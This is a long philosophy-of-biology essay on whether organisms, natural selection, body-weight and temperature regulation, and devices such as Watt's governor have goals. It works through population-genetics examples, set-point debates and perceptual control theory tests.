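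The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* shows what happens when the assumption fails. Some males carry a variant of the X chromosome with genes that disrupt sperm production, so that they produce no sperm containing a Y chromosome and have far fewer viable sperm in total. A simple calculation shows how such a variant could spread. Suppose that a normal male has 100 offspring. About 50 are daughters, who inherit his X chromosome, and the rest are sons, who inherit his Y. Now suppose that a male with the variant has only 70 offspring because of his damaged sperm. All 70 are daughters, and all of them inherit his X chromosome:

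normal X: 100 × ½ = 50 copies

sperm-killing X: 70 × 1 = 70 copies

The fly has lost 30 offspring, while its X chromosome has gained 20 copies. In males, the variant has the advantage as long as a carrier has more than half as many offspring as a normal male. The fly's mating behaviour still serves its reproductive success, but its sperm production reduces that success. A biologist who assumed that everything about the fly served its reproduction would not understand how it produces sperm.

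An ant infected with a liver fluke behaves as if it had two incompatible goals. Its foraging helps it survive, but its evening climb helps spread the parasite's genes rather than its own.

Okasha also imagines a gene that causes a female mouse to kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread, and biologists could explain why, but they could not explain the killing as something the mouse was trying to achieve, since it leaves her with fewer surviving offspring.

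Such conflicts are usually limited because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them, such as the fair division of chromosomes among sperm and eggs, and programmed cell death. So most of an organism's traits work towards the same end most of the time. Okasha concludes that treating an organism as an agent with the goal of fitness captures a real pattern in nature, although it remains metaphorical and fails where the pattern is absent. Whether such a description is useful can therefore depend on facts that biologists can check.

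Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as an agent that chooses among variants, and is more doubtful about the second. An organism could have a unity of purpose even if nothing like a choice had produced it. Selection itself seems to lack that unity. In some fruit flies, for example, it favours both a sperm-killing X chromosome and genes on other chromosomes that would stop the killing.

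### Whether there is a fact to get right

Mossio and Bich think a bacterium would have a goal even if no biologist ever found it helpful to say so. Dennett thinks that once we know how the bacterium works and which descriptions predict its behaviour, there is nothing left to discover about whether the goal is real. Bedau's argument leaves open whether goals exist independently of observers. He allows that value might be something observers project onto the world, in which case the goals that depend on value would be projections too.

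Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, propose an objective line between real and apparent goals, based on how far ahead a system can model the world. They ascribe agency in the full, human-like sense to systems that can work out what would happen if they acted in various ways. The weather and evolution do not do this, and neither does a simple thermostat, which responds only to the current temperature. On this proposal, the set point and the selection criterion are both only apparent goals.

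But *E. coli* probably falls there too, since it compares the present concentration with the recent past and doesn't appear to model what would happen if it swam elsewhere. Mossio and Bich put it on the other side, with people. Both lines could be objective, in that scientists could agree on which systems model the future and which produce their own parts. Beni and Friston say they use "genuine" for want of a better word, and don't insist that simpler kinds of goal-directedness are fake. Dennett could take that as support, because it leaves us free to choose the line that suits our purposes. A follower of Jonas would answer that the bacterium can starve no matter where we draw the line.

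## Whether natural selection steers towards anything

If selection doesn't reliably lead anywhere, it hardly matters whose goal it has or whether we only project that goal onto it. Population geneticists can partly settle whether selection does lead somewhere, because they can specify which individuals leave more offspring and calculate how the population will change over time.

### Wallace's governor

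The comparison between selection and a control device is as old as the theory. In *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type* (1858), Wallace wrote that selection acts exactly like the governor of a steam engine, which corrects irregularities almost before they show. He wanted to explain why animals seem so well balanced, with weak feet accompanying powerful wings and speed making up for a lack of weapons. An animal with an uncompensated weakness would struggle to stay alive, so its kind would die out before the imbalance became conspicuous. In a comment published alongside the essay, the biologist John Reiss reports that Gregory Bateson took the comparison as a clear recognition of negative feedback.

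But a governor holds an engine near one speed, and Wallace's principle only removes animals that are badly equipped. That sets a minimum rather than a target. In the same essay he argued that varieties move further and further from the original type, with no definite limit, which would be alarming behaviour in a steam engine. In 1866 he wrote to Darwin that nature doesn't so much select particular variations as "exterminate the most unfavourable ones". (The historian Peter Bowler thinks that Wallace had in mind competition between local varieties, not between individuals, so the governor may not even have been a comparison with selection in Darwin's sense.)

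### Returning to an optimum

Stabilising selection is a much better match for the governor. Suppose that the birds on an island differ in beak length, that one length is best for cracking the local seeds, and that fitness falls away on either side of it along a bell curve. Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, derived an equation for such cases:

change in mean per generation = −G/(ω² + P) × (mean − optimum)

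P is the total variance in beak length and G is the heritable part of it. ω² measures the width of the bell curve, so when ω² is small, even slight departures from the optimum substantially reduce fitness.

Take P = 1, G = 0.5 and ω² = 9, and start the population with beaks that average 4 units too long. Birds with shorter beaks leave more offspring. If we count each parent once for every offspring, the parents average 4 × 9/(9 + 1) = 3.6 units too long. Only half of the variation is heritable, so the next generation keeps half of this improvement and averages 3.8. The gap has shrunk by 5%, and it shrinks by another 5% in every later generation. It halves in

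ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 14 generations.

This is the equation of a proportional controller such as the heater. It moves the average back towards the optimum from either side, and it has the same leftover error as the heater. If the seeds change so that the best beak length moves by 0.01 units a generation, the average follows about 0.2 units behind, because only a gap of 0.2 produces a correction of 0.01.

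Chance also moves the average, because a finite population is a sample of what selection would produce on average. In Lande's model, the average varies around the optimum with variance (ω² + P)/2N, where N is the effective population size. With the numbers above, the standard deviation is about 0.32 units for 50 birds and 0.03 for 5,000. If there is a second optimum, a large population may take an extremely long time to reach it by chance, since Lande (1985), in *Expected time for random genetic drift of a population*, found that the expected wait grows roughly exponentially with population size. So selection can hold a population tightly around the nearest optimum, even when a better one exists.

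That is the strongest evidence that selection steers, but it has a rival explanation. A marble in a bowl of honey obeys the same kind of equation. The honey keeps the marble from overshooting, so near the bottom it covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance each second. Lande likewise notes that selection with constant fitnesses has no inertia and doesn't overshoot. We can't tell from the equation whether the population is more like the governor or the marble.

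The mechanism suggests that selection is more like the marble than the thermostat. Nothing in the population senses the average beak length or its distance from the optimum. A bird whose beak is 3 units off leaves about 61% as many offspring as a bird with the ideal beak, whatever the average is. The seeds determine the optimum, and no part of the population contains a record of it. The correction also depends on the genetic variance, G. If G falls to zero, the gap stays open however many birds starve. *Maintenance of genetic variability by mutation in a polygenic character* notes that Fisher showed in 1930 that stabilising selection itself depletes genetic variation. Selection therefore reduces its own ability to correct the average, as a thermostat would if keeping the room at 20 °C wore out its furnace, though mutation can replenish the variation.

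### An optimum that moves with the population

In this example, changes in beaks don't change the seeds. Robertson (1991), in *Feedback Theory and Darwinian Evolution*, gives the similar case of polar bears, whose thicker fur doesn't alter the climate, and says that this case has no feedback loop at all. He means a loop that runs from organisms to their environment and back, which is different from the loop in Lande's equation. When organisms are a large part of each other's environment, as they often are, the optimum can move as they evolve.

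Robertson's main example is body size. If an animal slightly larger than its fellows wins more fights and gets more food and mates, the best size is a little above the average, whatever the average is. As the animals evolve to be larger, the best size increases too. A thermostat with the same design would keep resetting itself to one degree above the current room temperature. Eventually the physical disadvantages of being huge may stop the process, or the species may go extinct. Robertson thinks this could explain some recurring patterns in the fossil record, though he admits that the patterns don't prove it.

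Lande reached a similar conclusion about traits that decide rank in a dominance hierarchy. Large individuals do well at the expense of the rest, so the average size settles above what would be best for the population. He thought this kind of maladaptive evolution was fairly frequent.

### Selection in a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma makes the decline easy to calculate. Individuals meet at random in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator has 0 and the defector has 5. Offspring behave as their parents do.

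In a population with 90% cooperators, the averages are

cooperators: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

defectors: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

whole population: 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89

Defectors do better, so they become more common. Cooperators make up 84% of the next generation, and the population's average payoff falls to 2.815. For any share x of cooperators, the average is 1 + 3x − x², which falls as x falls. Selection continues until practically everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1.

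In this game, natural selection has quite reliably approached an end state in which the population does not do well. Each defector, though, is doing as well as it can given what the others do, because a lone cooperator among defectors would get 0 instead of 1. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, use such games to show that maximising individual fitness and maximising mean fitness are different. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, adds a second distinction, between where a population comes to rest and which way it moves before that. Together, the two distinctions give four claims that people might be making when they say that selection maximises fitness. Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, argues that none of the four entails any of the others.

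Selection can also draw a population towards a trait that does worse than similar alternatives. Suppose that birds evolve beaks suited to the most common size of seed. Once nearly all of them eat that size, competition for it may be so fierce that birds with slightly larger or smaller beaks do better. The population may then split in two. Biologists who study such models call the beak size at which this happens an evolutionary branching point. Selection may also have no end state. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each type spreads by beating the one before it, and the population can cycle indefinitely.

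Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, considers it implausible that populations maximise anything closely related to mean fitness when fitness depends on how common each type is. This counts against the view that selection in these cases must be maximising some quantity biologists haven't yet found.

### Fisher's theorem

R. A. Fisher probably didn't mean his 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection to rule out a fall in mean fitness, because he later constructed an example of one himself. The theorem seems to rule it out because it equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness, and a variance can't be negative.

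George Price proposed in 1972 that the theorem covers only part of the change. Fisher defined a gene's *average effect* as, roughly, the difference that one extra copy would make to the fitness of a randomly chosen individual. In the modern reading, the theorem gives the change in mean fitness that would have occurred if every gene's average effect had stayed as it was. For separate generations,

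partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness

where the additive variance is the part that the average effects account for. *What was Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* likewise defends the theorem as true, provided that its terms have exactly the meanings Fisher gave them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each type breeds true, so its average effect is simply its payoff. The variance in payoff at the start is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.7)² = 0.325. The first generation of selection then works out as follows:

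partial change: 0.325 / 2.89 = +0.112

change because payoffs fell: −0.187

total change: −0.075

The high earners became more common, which would have raised the average by 0.112 if nobody's earnings had changed. But everyone now meets fewer cooperators and earns less. Fisher's theorem correctly gives the 0.112 increase but doesn't include this fall in earnings.

Some theorists, including Alan Grafen, regard the first line as the effect of natural selection and the second as a change in the environment. If they are right, selection always pushes mean fitness upwards, but changes in the environment sometimes push it down by more. Birch objects that selection often causes both. That is true here, since cooperators became rarer only because selection favoured defectors. Okasha suggested in 2008 that the partial change is the change selection would produce in a constant environment, if "environment"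 includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that selection can't act in an environment like that, because it changes the mix of genes whenever it acts. The reply seems right about what selection steers towards, although the theorem may be useful for other purposes.

Part of the confusion comes from reading Fisher's fundamental theorem as a version of Sewall Wright's adaptive landscape, in which populations climb hills of mean fitness. Frank (2011), in *Wright’s adaptive landscape versus Fisher’s fundamental theorem*, argues that the two are incommensurable. Wright was modelling in detail how actual populations change, which Fisher's theorem doesn't do.

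### Genes in combination

Mean fitness can fall even if no individual's fitness depends on how others behave. It doesn't fall in the simplest models of sexual reproduction, which have a single gene, random mating, constant fitnesses and differences only in survival. But in 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a two-gene model in which mean fitness decreased and the population came to rest far from any fitness peak. He concluded that the whole idea of an adaptive landscape was a mistake.

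A simpler example than Moran's shows how inheritance can undo what selection has favoured. Suppose one gene comes in versions A and a, another comes in versions B and b, and each individual carries one version of each. AB and ab have a fitness of 1, while Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. Start with equal numbers of AB and ab. Half of all matings are between an AB and an ab, and if the genes are inherited independently, half of the offspring of those matings are Ab or aB. These make up a quarter of the new generation, so mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.875.

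Selection favours a gene if its present carriers do better than others, regardless of what the gene will do when combined with different genes a generation later. A similar problem arises with a single gene when the best type has two different versions of it. One copy of the sickle-cell gene, for example, protects against malaria, while two cause anaemia. A population can't remain made up entirely of people with one copy, because a quarter of their children would have none and another quarter would have two.

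### Grafen's maximising individuals

Ecologists who study animal behaviour mostly treat animals as fitness maximisers, with considerable success. Since 1999, Grafen has tried to give this practice a mathematical basis through his Formal Darwinism project. He thinks individuals appear to maximise their *inclusive fitness*, which counts an animal's own reproduction together with its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. If he is right, biologists have a general reason to expect the unity of purpose that Okasha requires before treating an organism as an agent.

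Grafen represents selection with an equation of Price's. Give each individual a score p, such as the proportion of its copies of a gene that are of a certain version. If individuals pass on their scores without bias, then

change in average p = Cov(w, p) / average w

where w is the number of offspring. The covariance is positive if individuals with high scores tend to have more offspring. He represents design with a method from economics, in which an individual has a set of available options and does best by choosing the one with the highest value of some quantity.

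Grafen then proves four links between natural selection and optimisation. If every individual has the best available option, no possible gene is associated with fitness, and no available alternative would spread. The converse also holds. If all individuals do equally badly, gene frequencies don't change, but a better option would spread if it appeared. If some individuals do better than others, every gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with how well its carriers do. The proofs assume no mutation, fair inheritance, and that all individuals face the same problem. His 2002 version also excluded social interactions. In 2006 he included them by using inclusive fitness, but still assumed that fitness doesn't depend on how common each type is.

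Okasha and Paternotte accept Grafen's mathematics but doubt that it supports the ecologists. The links hold in the sickle-cell case, where selection never gets everyone to the best type. They would also hold if genetic obstacles like that were everywhere and animals were badly designed as a result. Ecologists assume that such obstacles are rare, or that evolution eventually overcomes them. That assumption may be reasonable, but its justification is the success of their research, not Grafen's proofs.

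Birch makes the same point about end states. Grafen's links describe a special condition in which no possible gene is associated with fitness and no available alternative would spread. A population in which everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell gene meets that condition, but the next generation does not. A population can also settle permanently at a mixture of good and bad types without meeting the condition, because the condition covers genes that could exist but don't. The links also hold equally for populations that cycle and populations that steadily improve.

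Grafen had pointed out the awkward cases himself and conceded that they might call the value of the links into question. But he described them as exceptional and still thought that something close to fitness maximisation should be expected very generally. In his reply to the commentators, *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), he admitted to some overselling, particularly over whether the project covers all biological design. He rejected every charge of substantive technical error, and left open whether an optimisation problem is the right way to represent design. His critics' main complaint was about what the proofs show, so the absence of technical errors doesn't answer it.

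Peter Hammerstein defends the ecologists more directly. He compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before the last one. Genetic details determine the temporary stops, but sooner or later a mutation arises that lets the population move on. In the sickle-cell case, this might be a gene that protects against malaria without causing anaemia. At the final stop, every individual is doing the best it can given what the others do. Reaching that stop requires that the environment stay the same for long enough and that the right mutations occur, and a theorist can't prove either in advance. Birch suggests working backwards instead. If a trait turns out to be close to the best available, then the conditions for reaching it were probably met, and biologists can look for evidence of them.

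### How selection does on the four tests

Whether natural selection steers towards anything depends on the goal proposed for it. High mean fitness is a poor candidate. It can't explain why the cooperators disappear, because mean fitness falls in every generation.

An optimum fixed by the environment is a much better candidate for something selection steers towards. Selection can fail to reach it, as when the birds run out of heritable variation and starve because their beaks don't suit the seeds on their island. The optimum also explains more than the bottom of the bowl does. Being at the bottom has no effect that explains why the marble is there, whereas beaks of a certain length are common because of what they do to seeds. But this explanation is about individual birds, and the fact that the average beak length is at the optimum plays no part in it.

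The third test, whether the goal is one definite thing, is harder to judge. With constant fitnesses and a single optimum, the best beak for each bird is also the average beak that gives the population its highest mean fitness, so nobody could tell by watching the birds which of the two selection was heading for. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection favours defectors even though this lowers mean fitness, so mean fitness can't be the target. Robertson's growing animals have no fixed best size either. In both cases, all that still holds is that heritable types that out-reproduce their rivals become more common, which gives selection a direction at each moment but no fixed end point.

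Selection fails the fourth test even in the most favourable case, because the optimum is set by the seeds rather than by anything in the population. Suppose a pigeon fancier measures her birds every year and breeds from those closest to a show standard. Their beaks might approach the standard by the same 5% a generation, and the standard would be a goal, but only the fancier would have that goal.

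## Whether a set point is a fact about the system

A thermostat has a dial that someone can read and turn, whereas no part of a population records the optimum that selection approaches. Bodies hold their weight and temperature fairly steady, but nobody has found anything in them that corresponds to the dial. Physiologists have argued for decades about whether the body contains set points or whether physiologists have merely attributed them to quantities that stay roughly constant.

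### A weight that settles

Suppose that a man eats 2,500 kcal a day whatever he weighs, and that his body uses 1,000 kcal a day plus 20 for every kilogram of weight. His weight is stable when the two are equal:

2,500 = 1,000 + 20 × weight

weight = 75 kg

Suppose a man always eats 2,500 kcal a day and his weight is steady at 75 kg. If an illness takes him down to 70 kg, he uses only 2,400 kcal a day, and the other 100 go into new tissue. The surplus shrinks as he gains weight and reaches zero at 75 kg. If each kilogram stores about 6,600 kcal, he regains half of what he lost in about 230 days. Nothing in his body records the figure of 75 kg or compares his weight with it, though he seems to be defending that weight. Physiologists call such a level a settling point.

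The algebra makes it easy to mistake a settling point for a set point:

daily surplus = 2,500 − (1,000 + 20 × weight) = 20 × (75 − weight)

This has the same form as the equation for the proportional heater, with 75 kg in place of the set point. But 75 is only 1,500 divided by 20. If the man starts eating 2,600 kcal a day, he settles at 80 kg and returns to that weight after his next illness.

A second man uses energy in the same way, but he eats 80 kcal a day less for every kilogram he is above 75 kg and 80 more for every kilogram below. If richer food adds 100 kcal to his daily intake, he settles at 76 kg instead of 80, because at 76 kg he eats 80 kcal less and burns 20 more. In a year without illness or changes in diet, both men would weigh 75 kg throughout, so you couldn't tell them apart by their weight, even though they would respond differently to an intervention.

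That still doesn't show that the second man has a set point. We can write his daily intake in three ways:

2,500 + 80 × (75 − weight)

2,100 + 80 × (80 − weight)

8,500 − 80 × weight

All three give the same intake at every weight. The first seems to compare his weight with a reference of 75 kg, the second with 80 kg, and the third with nothing. Changing his diet reveals how strongly his appetite resists a change in weight, but not whether his brain stores a target. (A controller that accumulated its error would leave less room for choice, because it would bring him back to exactly 75 kg after a lasting change in diet.)

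Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, distinguishes a set point, which is an input to a system, from a settling point, which is an output. Wirtshafter and Davis argued in 1977 that feedback without a reference could account for the data on body weight. Even rats that kept to a new weight after brain damage fit this account, because the damage might have changed the strength of the feedback. They thought that only finding a set point in the brain would justify assuming there was one. Forty years later, Geary wrote that the set point "remains to be discovered".

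### Whether the body defends its weight

According to *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011), the average 45-year-old man in western Europe takes in only about 0.27% more energy in a year than he uses. The average daily excess is roughly the energy it takes to walk 150 metres. The first man's intake matches his expenditure perfectly at 75 kg with no control of his appetite, so a close match doesn't show that the body must control its weight very precisely, though people often conclude that it does.

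Better evidence comes from changing people's weight. In the Minnesota Experiment, published in 1950, volunteers on a very low-calorie diet lost a quarter of their body weight and then levelled off, as both men would. Afterwards they overate and regained the weight fast, whereas the first man would have gone back to his old meals and regained it slowly. A later analysis linked the overeating partly to how much fat and lean tissue each volunteer had lost. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers overfed animals by tube. After prolonged overfeeding, two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days.

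A starved volunteer knows he has been starved, which might affect how he eats. Geary describes a study by Polidori and colleagues that largely avoids this problem. The patients took a diabetes drug that made them lose glucose in their urine, so they lost weight without dieting. The researchers estimated food intake from changes in body composition and fitted a feedback model with no set point to those estimates.

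Supporters of a set point can cite the hormone leptin, which fat tissue releases and which acts on the brain. People whose leptin gene doesn't work overeat severely and become obese. Leptin looks much like the signal Kennedy proposed in 1953, when he suggested that the brain compares a measure of body fat with a target. But a signal of body fat could also reduce appetite without being compared with a target, as in the third equation.

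A fixed target also fits badly with the spread of obesity since the 1980s, or with people gaining weight when they marry or go to college. Speakman and colleagues object to saying that these people's set points have moved, because a set point that changes with marital status or television isn't "set", and the idea is no longer useful if researchers adjust it to fit whatever weight they find.

Body weight may have two limits, according to the "dual intervention point" model. Weight settles passively between the limits, and the body resists changes beyond them. Suppose a man has limits of 65 and 85 kg. An extra 100 kcal a day takes him to 80 kg without resistance. An extra 300 would take him to 90 kg, but his body starts to resist at 85. A researcher who tried only the smaller change would wrongly conclude that the man's body doesn't regulate its weight.

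The risk of starvation would set the lower limit and the risk of predation would set the upper one. *Obesity* describes mathematical models in which these risks roughly cancel out over a wide range of fatness, so selection would do little to favour a single weight. Speakman thinks that our ancestors' upper limits drifted apart once fire and weapons had protected them from predators, which would explain why only some people become obese when food is plentiful. However, *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* points out that nobody knows how the body would keep weight below the upper limit. For now, researchers infer that limit from people's weights, much as they inferred the set point.

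*Models of body weight and fatness regulation* reports that the positions can be brought closer by treating set points and passive settling as the two ends of a range of feedback gain. There is no sharp line between them. If appetite does not respond to weight gain, the extra 100 kcal adds 5 kg. If appetite falls by 80 kcal for each kilogram gained, the increase is 1 kg, and if it falls by 380 kcal, the increase is 0.25 kg.

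Other interventions can also reveal the gain. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* treats body fat as the point where two lines cross. One line gives the fat that each level of intake would sustain, and the other gives appetite at each level of fat. Suppose both men take up exercise that burns 200 kcal a day. The first keeps eating 2,500 kcal and settles at 65 kg, while the second eats 2,660 kcal and settles at 73 kg. Like the second man, exercising rodents lose fat and eat more. This is evidence for feedback, but not for a stored target. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (2018) found no consensus on how human weight control works.

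### One temperature or several loops

People who disagree about why 37 °C is a goal of the body usually assume that the body has one target temperature. In the older physiological model, a controller in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, compares body temperature with a reference and triggers responses such as shivering and sweating. This model explains fever well, because someone whose set point has risen to 39 °C will shiver at 38 °C.

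Romanovsky (2006), in *Thermoregulation*, rejected the idea of a single controller and proposed that each response has its own loop with its own nerve pathways. Each loop is triggered by a different combination of skin and deep-body temperatures. The loops coordinate because they all affect the same body. For example, if widening the blood vessels in the skin cools the body enough, sweating never starts. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* compares the arrangement to a cane held by ropes.

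Shock caused by bacterial toxins provides some evidence against a single set point. The brain temperature at which animals start producing extra heat falls by about 2 °C, but the temperature at which they widen the vessels in their tails to lose heat falls by a few tenths of a degree at most. Lowering a single set point would move both thresholds together. Critics reply that an animal in shock needs narrow vessels to maintain its blood pressure, so its tail isn't free to respond to temperature. Romanovsky answers that the reason doesn't matter as long as the thresholds can move independently. That answer seems inadequate, since one temperature controller competing with a separate blood-pressure system could produce the same result. His anatomical evidence is stronger. Distinct groups of neurons control the different responses, and nobody has found a mechanism that coordinates them.

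*The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018) presents the federation of independent loops as the consensus, but *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* (2020) still describes the older model, a thermostat in the hypothalamus with a set point.

Romanovsky wanted to replace "set point" with "balance point", meaning the temperature at which the body settles. Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology*, also reject the master controller but keep the term "set point", which they define as the temperature at which one particular response rises above its resting level. Suppose that sweating starts at 37 °C and removes 100 watts for each degree above that. Someone who must lose 50 watts by sweating will stay at 37.5 °C, and someone who must lose 150 watts will stay at 38.5 °C. If either were cooled to 37 °C, they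 would stop sweating and warm up again. In their view, the body works to balance heat gained and heat lost, not to reach a target temperature.

A set point in this sense is a fact about a loop, because researchers can find out where sweating starts. (The second man's appetite has no such starting point, which is why 75 kg and 80 kg served equally well in the equations.) But the threshold for sweating isn't a temperature the body is trying to reach. In practice, the body defends a steady temperature near 37 °C, and that temperature depends on how much heat there is to lose. If purposes are reference signals, as Powers held, a body built like this has no purpose of being at 37 °C. If resisting disturbances is enough for a purpose, it has one, though the target is approximate.

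### Watt's governor

Anyone can take apart a steam engine's governor and see exactly what it contains. Its spinning arms hang from hinges on a spindle, and a linkage closes the steam valve as the arms spread.

For a simple governor with its hinges at the spindle and light arms of length L, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle depends on the speed of rotation ω:

cos θ = (strength of gravity) / (ω² × L)

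If the arms are 50 cm long, they hang at 45° at about 50 revolutions a minute. If the valve lets through just enough steam for the engine's present load at this angle, the engine runs steadily at that speed. A heavier load needs more steam, and if the valve supplies it when the arms are at 40°, the engine will run at about 48. If an engineer adjusts the linkage so that the original amount of steam flows at 60°, the engine will run at about 60 revolutions a minute with its original load.

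The engineer can set the speed, but no part of the governor is a symbol for "50". The speed depends on gravity, the arms, the linkage and the load together. Mitchell and colleagues describe a water tank with the same property. Floats on levers open its inlet and outlet valves, and the lengths of the levers help to set the water level. *Artificial homeostatic temperature regulation via bio-inspired feedback mechanisms* describes a project that produced an electronic temperature regulator whose set point is inherent in the circuit but not known in advance.

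In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that minds might work without representations. One could design a governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with a stored number and calculates how far to move the valve. In Watt's governor, the arms and the engine instead continuously influence each other, and van Gelder thought equations for how they change together describe this better than talk of representation does.

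William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine, because the angle varies with the speed and the valve responds to the speed only through the angle. Van Gelder and Bechtel seem to require different things of a representation, which is probably why neither argument has ended the dispute. But even if Bechtel is right, the angle represents only the engine's *actual* speed. The adjustment of the linkage would have to count as the representation of the target speed, and it isn't a signal that the governor compares with anything.

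The governor poses a problem for Okasha's suggestion that goal-directed systems might all contain a representation of the goal and compare it with the actual state. It resists disturbances, and an engineer can change the speed it maintains, but it doesn't compare a representation of that speed with the actual speed. Either the governor has no goal, or a system can have a goal without a separate representation of it.

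### Testing for the controlled variable

Perceptual control theory, which Powers founded, has a method for finding out what a system controls. The researcher guesses a variable, works out how much a disturbance would change it if nothing were controlling it, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes by much less than that, the system may be controlling it. If it changes by the full amount, the researcher guesses another variable. In the heated room, the temperature passes this first test, because a 10-degree drop outdoors lowers it by only 1 degree instead of 10.

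A researcher can tell how well someone is controlling a variable without knowing its reference value. MindReadings' *Nature of Control* asks people to hold a cursor about an inch to the right of a target on a screen. Their average distance from the target is large, which makes their control look poor, but the distance varies little, which shows that they are controlling the cursor well.

The steadiest variable in a system is not necessarily the one being regulated. Mitchell and colleagues describe a vacuum flask standing in a water bath with a heater and a thermostat. Insulation keeps the temperature of the water in the flask steadiest, but the thermostat senses only the water in the bath.

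The guess can also be wrong when the task seems to make the answer obvious. In *Just Following Instructions*, Marken describes a task in which people seem to control the size of a disk on a screen. Changing the size of the disk next to it as well shows that they are controlling the relation between the two.

Marken also tested what people control when they follow a moving target. Two participants moved a mouse forwards and backwards to keep a cursor level with a target that drifted up and down. They may have been controlling the vertical distance between the two, which is the more obvious guess, or the angle between the horizontal and a line from the cursor to the target. Both are zero when the cursor is level with the target, so moving the target up and down disturbs both.

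To distinguish control of the angle from control of the vertical distance, the experiment varied the horizontal gap between cursor and target from 0 to 980 pixels (20 cm). If the cursor is 20 pixels too low, the angle is about 11° with a gap of 100 pixels, but only about 1° with a gap of 980. Someone controlling the angle should therefore respond less to the same vertical error when the gap is wide. The ordinary test looks for resistance to a disturbance, which wouldn't work here because the participants couldn't change the gap. Instead, the experiment compared the participants with computer models of the two kinds of control doing the same task. Each participant did ten one-minute trials, an easy and a difficult one at each of five gaps.

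Both participants tracked less accurately as the gap widened. The model that controlled the angle matched this decline with an average squared correlation of 0.99, against 0.51 for the model that controlled distance. The distance model could match their overall accuracy if it assumed that people see distance less clearly across a wide gap, but this took four extra numbers, one for each of the wider gaps. The angle model needed only one, for a small amount of random noise, and it also followed the participants' moment-by-moment movements more closely.

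This is good evidence for angle over distance in these two people. It doesn't rule out a third variable that nobody tried, and the experimenter has to supply the candidates to test. Researchers who apply similar tests to trained AI models have the same problem.

### The candle beside the thermostat

Room temperature passed the test when the weather changed, but the temperature at the thermostat's sensor would have passed too, because the two rose and fell together. A candle placed beside the sensor would warm it more than the rest of the room, so the test could then show which of the two temperatures the thermostat controls.

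Take the heater with a loop gain of 9 and a set point of 20 °C, on a day when it is 5 °C outside. Without the candle, both the room and the sensor are at 18.5 °C. Suppose that the candle keeps the sensor 3 degrees warmer than the room and has almost no effect on the rest of the house. Then

room − 5 = 9 × (20 − (room + 3))

room = 15.8 °C

sensor = 18.8 °C

If the heater's output had stayed the same, the sensor would have warmed by 3 degrees and the room would have stayed at 18.5 °C. Instead, the heater reduced its output, so the sensor warmed by only 0.3 degrees and the room cooled by 2.7. The heater controls the temperature at its sensor, and it keeps the room warm only as long as the sensor and room temperatures rise and fall together.

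The householder will say that the thermostat is no longer doing its job. The test can't detect this failure, because the heater still controls the temperature at its sensor as well as before.

The candle also doesn't settle exactly what the device controls. If the sensor is a metal strip that bends as it warms, the candle changes both its temperature and its curvature. Bending the strip with a finger would separate the two, because the heater would then hold the curvature fairly steady while the strip's temperature changed. Each such test places the controlled variable deeper inside the device. The strip's curvature may be the most accurate answer, but it wouldn't explain to a visitor why the house is warm in January.

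## What selection settles about the goals of what it selects

The criterion that selected a system is usually not enough to identify the system's goal, because whatever meets the criterion usually does several other things at the same time, and any of these might be the goal. The criterion also doesn't show whether the system has a goal at all. The same criterion might favour an animal that wants something, an animal that merely reacts, or an object that falls over at the right moment.

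### The sorting toy

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to separate what a selection process favours from what happens to come along with it. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) describes the toy as a cylinder with three levels. Balls fall from one level to the next through holes, which are smaller lower down. The small balls are red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. Shaking the toy sends all the red balls to the bottom. The toy has then selected balls that are both red and small, but they fell through because they were small. Sober says that there was selection *of* red balls and selection *for* smallness.

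Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines both terms for organisms. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that don't, whatever the reason. We can tell the two apart in the toy by asking about balls that were not in the batch. A small yellow ball would have reached the bottom, and a large red one would not. Polar bears' thick fur is both warm and heavy, but a heavy coat that let the cold in would have been useless, so there was selection for warmth and only selection of weight.

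Selected-effects theorists need this distinction to tell functions from by-products. It works well for hearts, where pumping is the function and thumping is a by-product, but less well when both of the linked properties contributed to selection.

### Flies and dark specks

Leopard frogs shoot out their tongues at small dark things that move past at a certain distance and speed. They can't tell a fly from a pellet that moves in the same way. The mechanism kept their ancestors fed because enough of the small dark moving things around them were flies. (Real frogs eat other prey too, but philosophers usually leave that out.)

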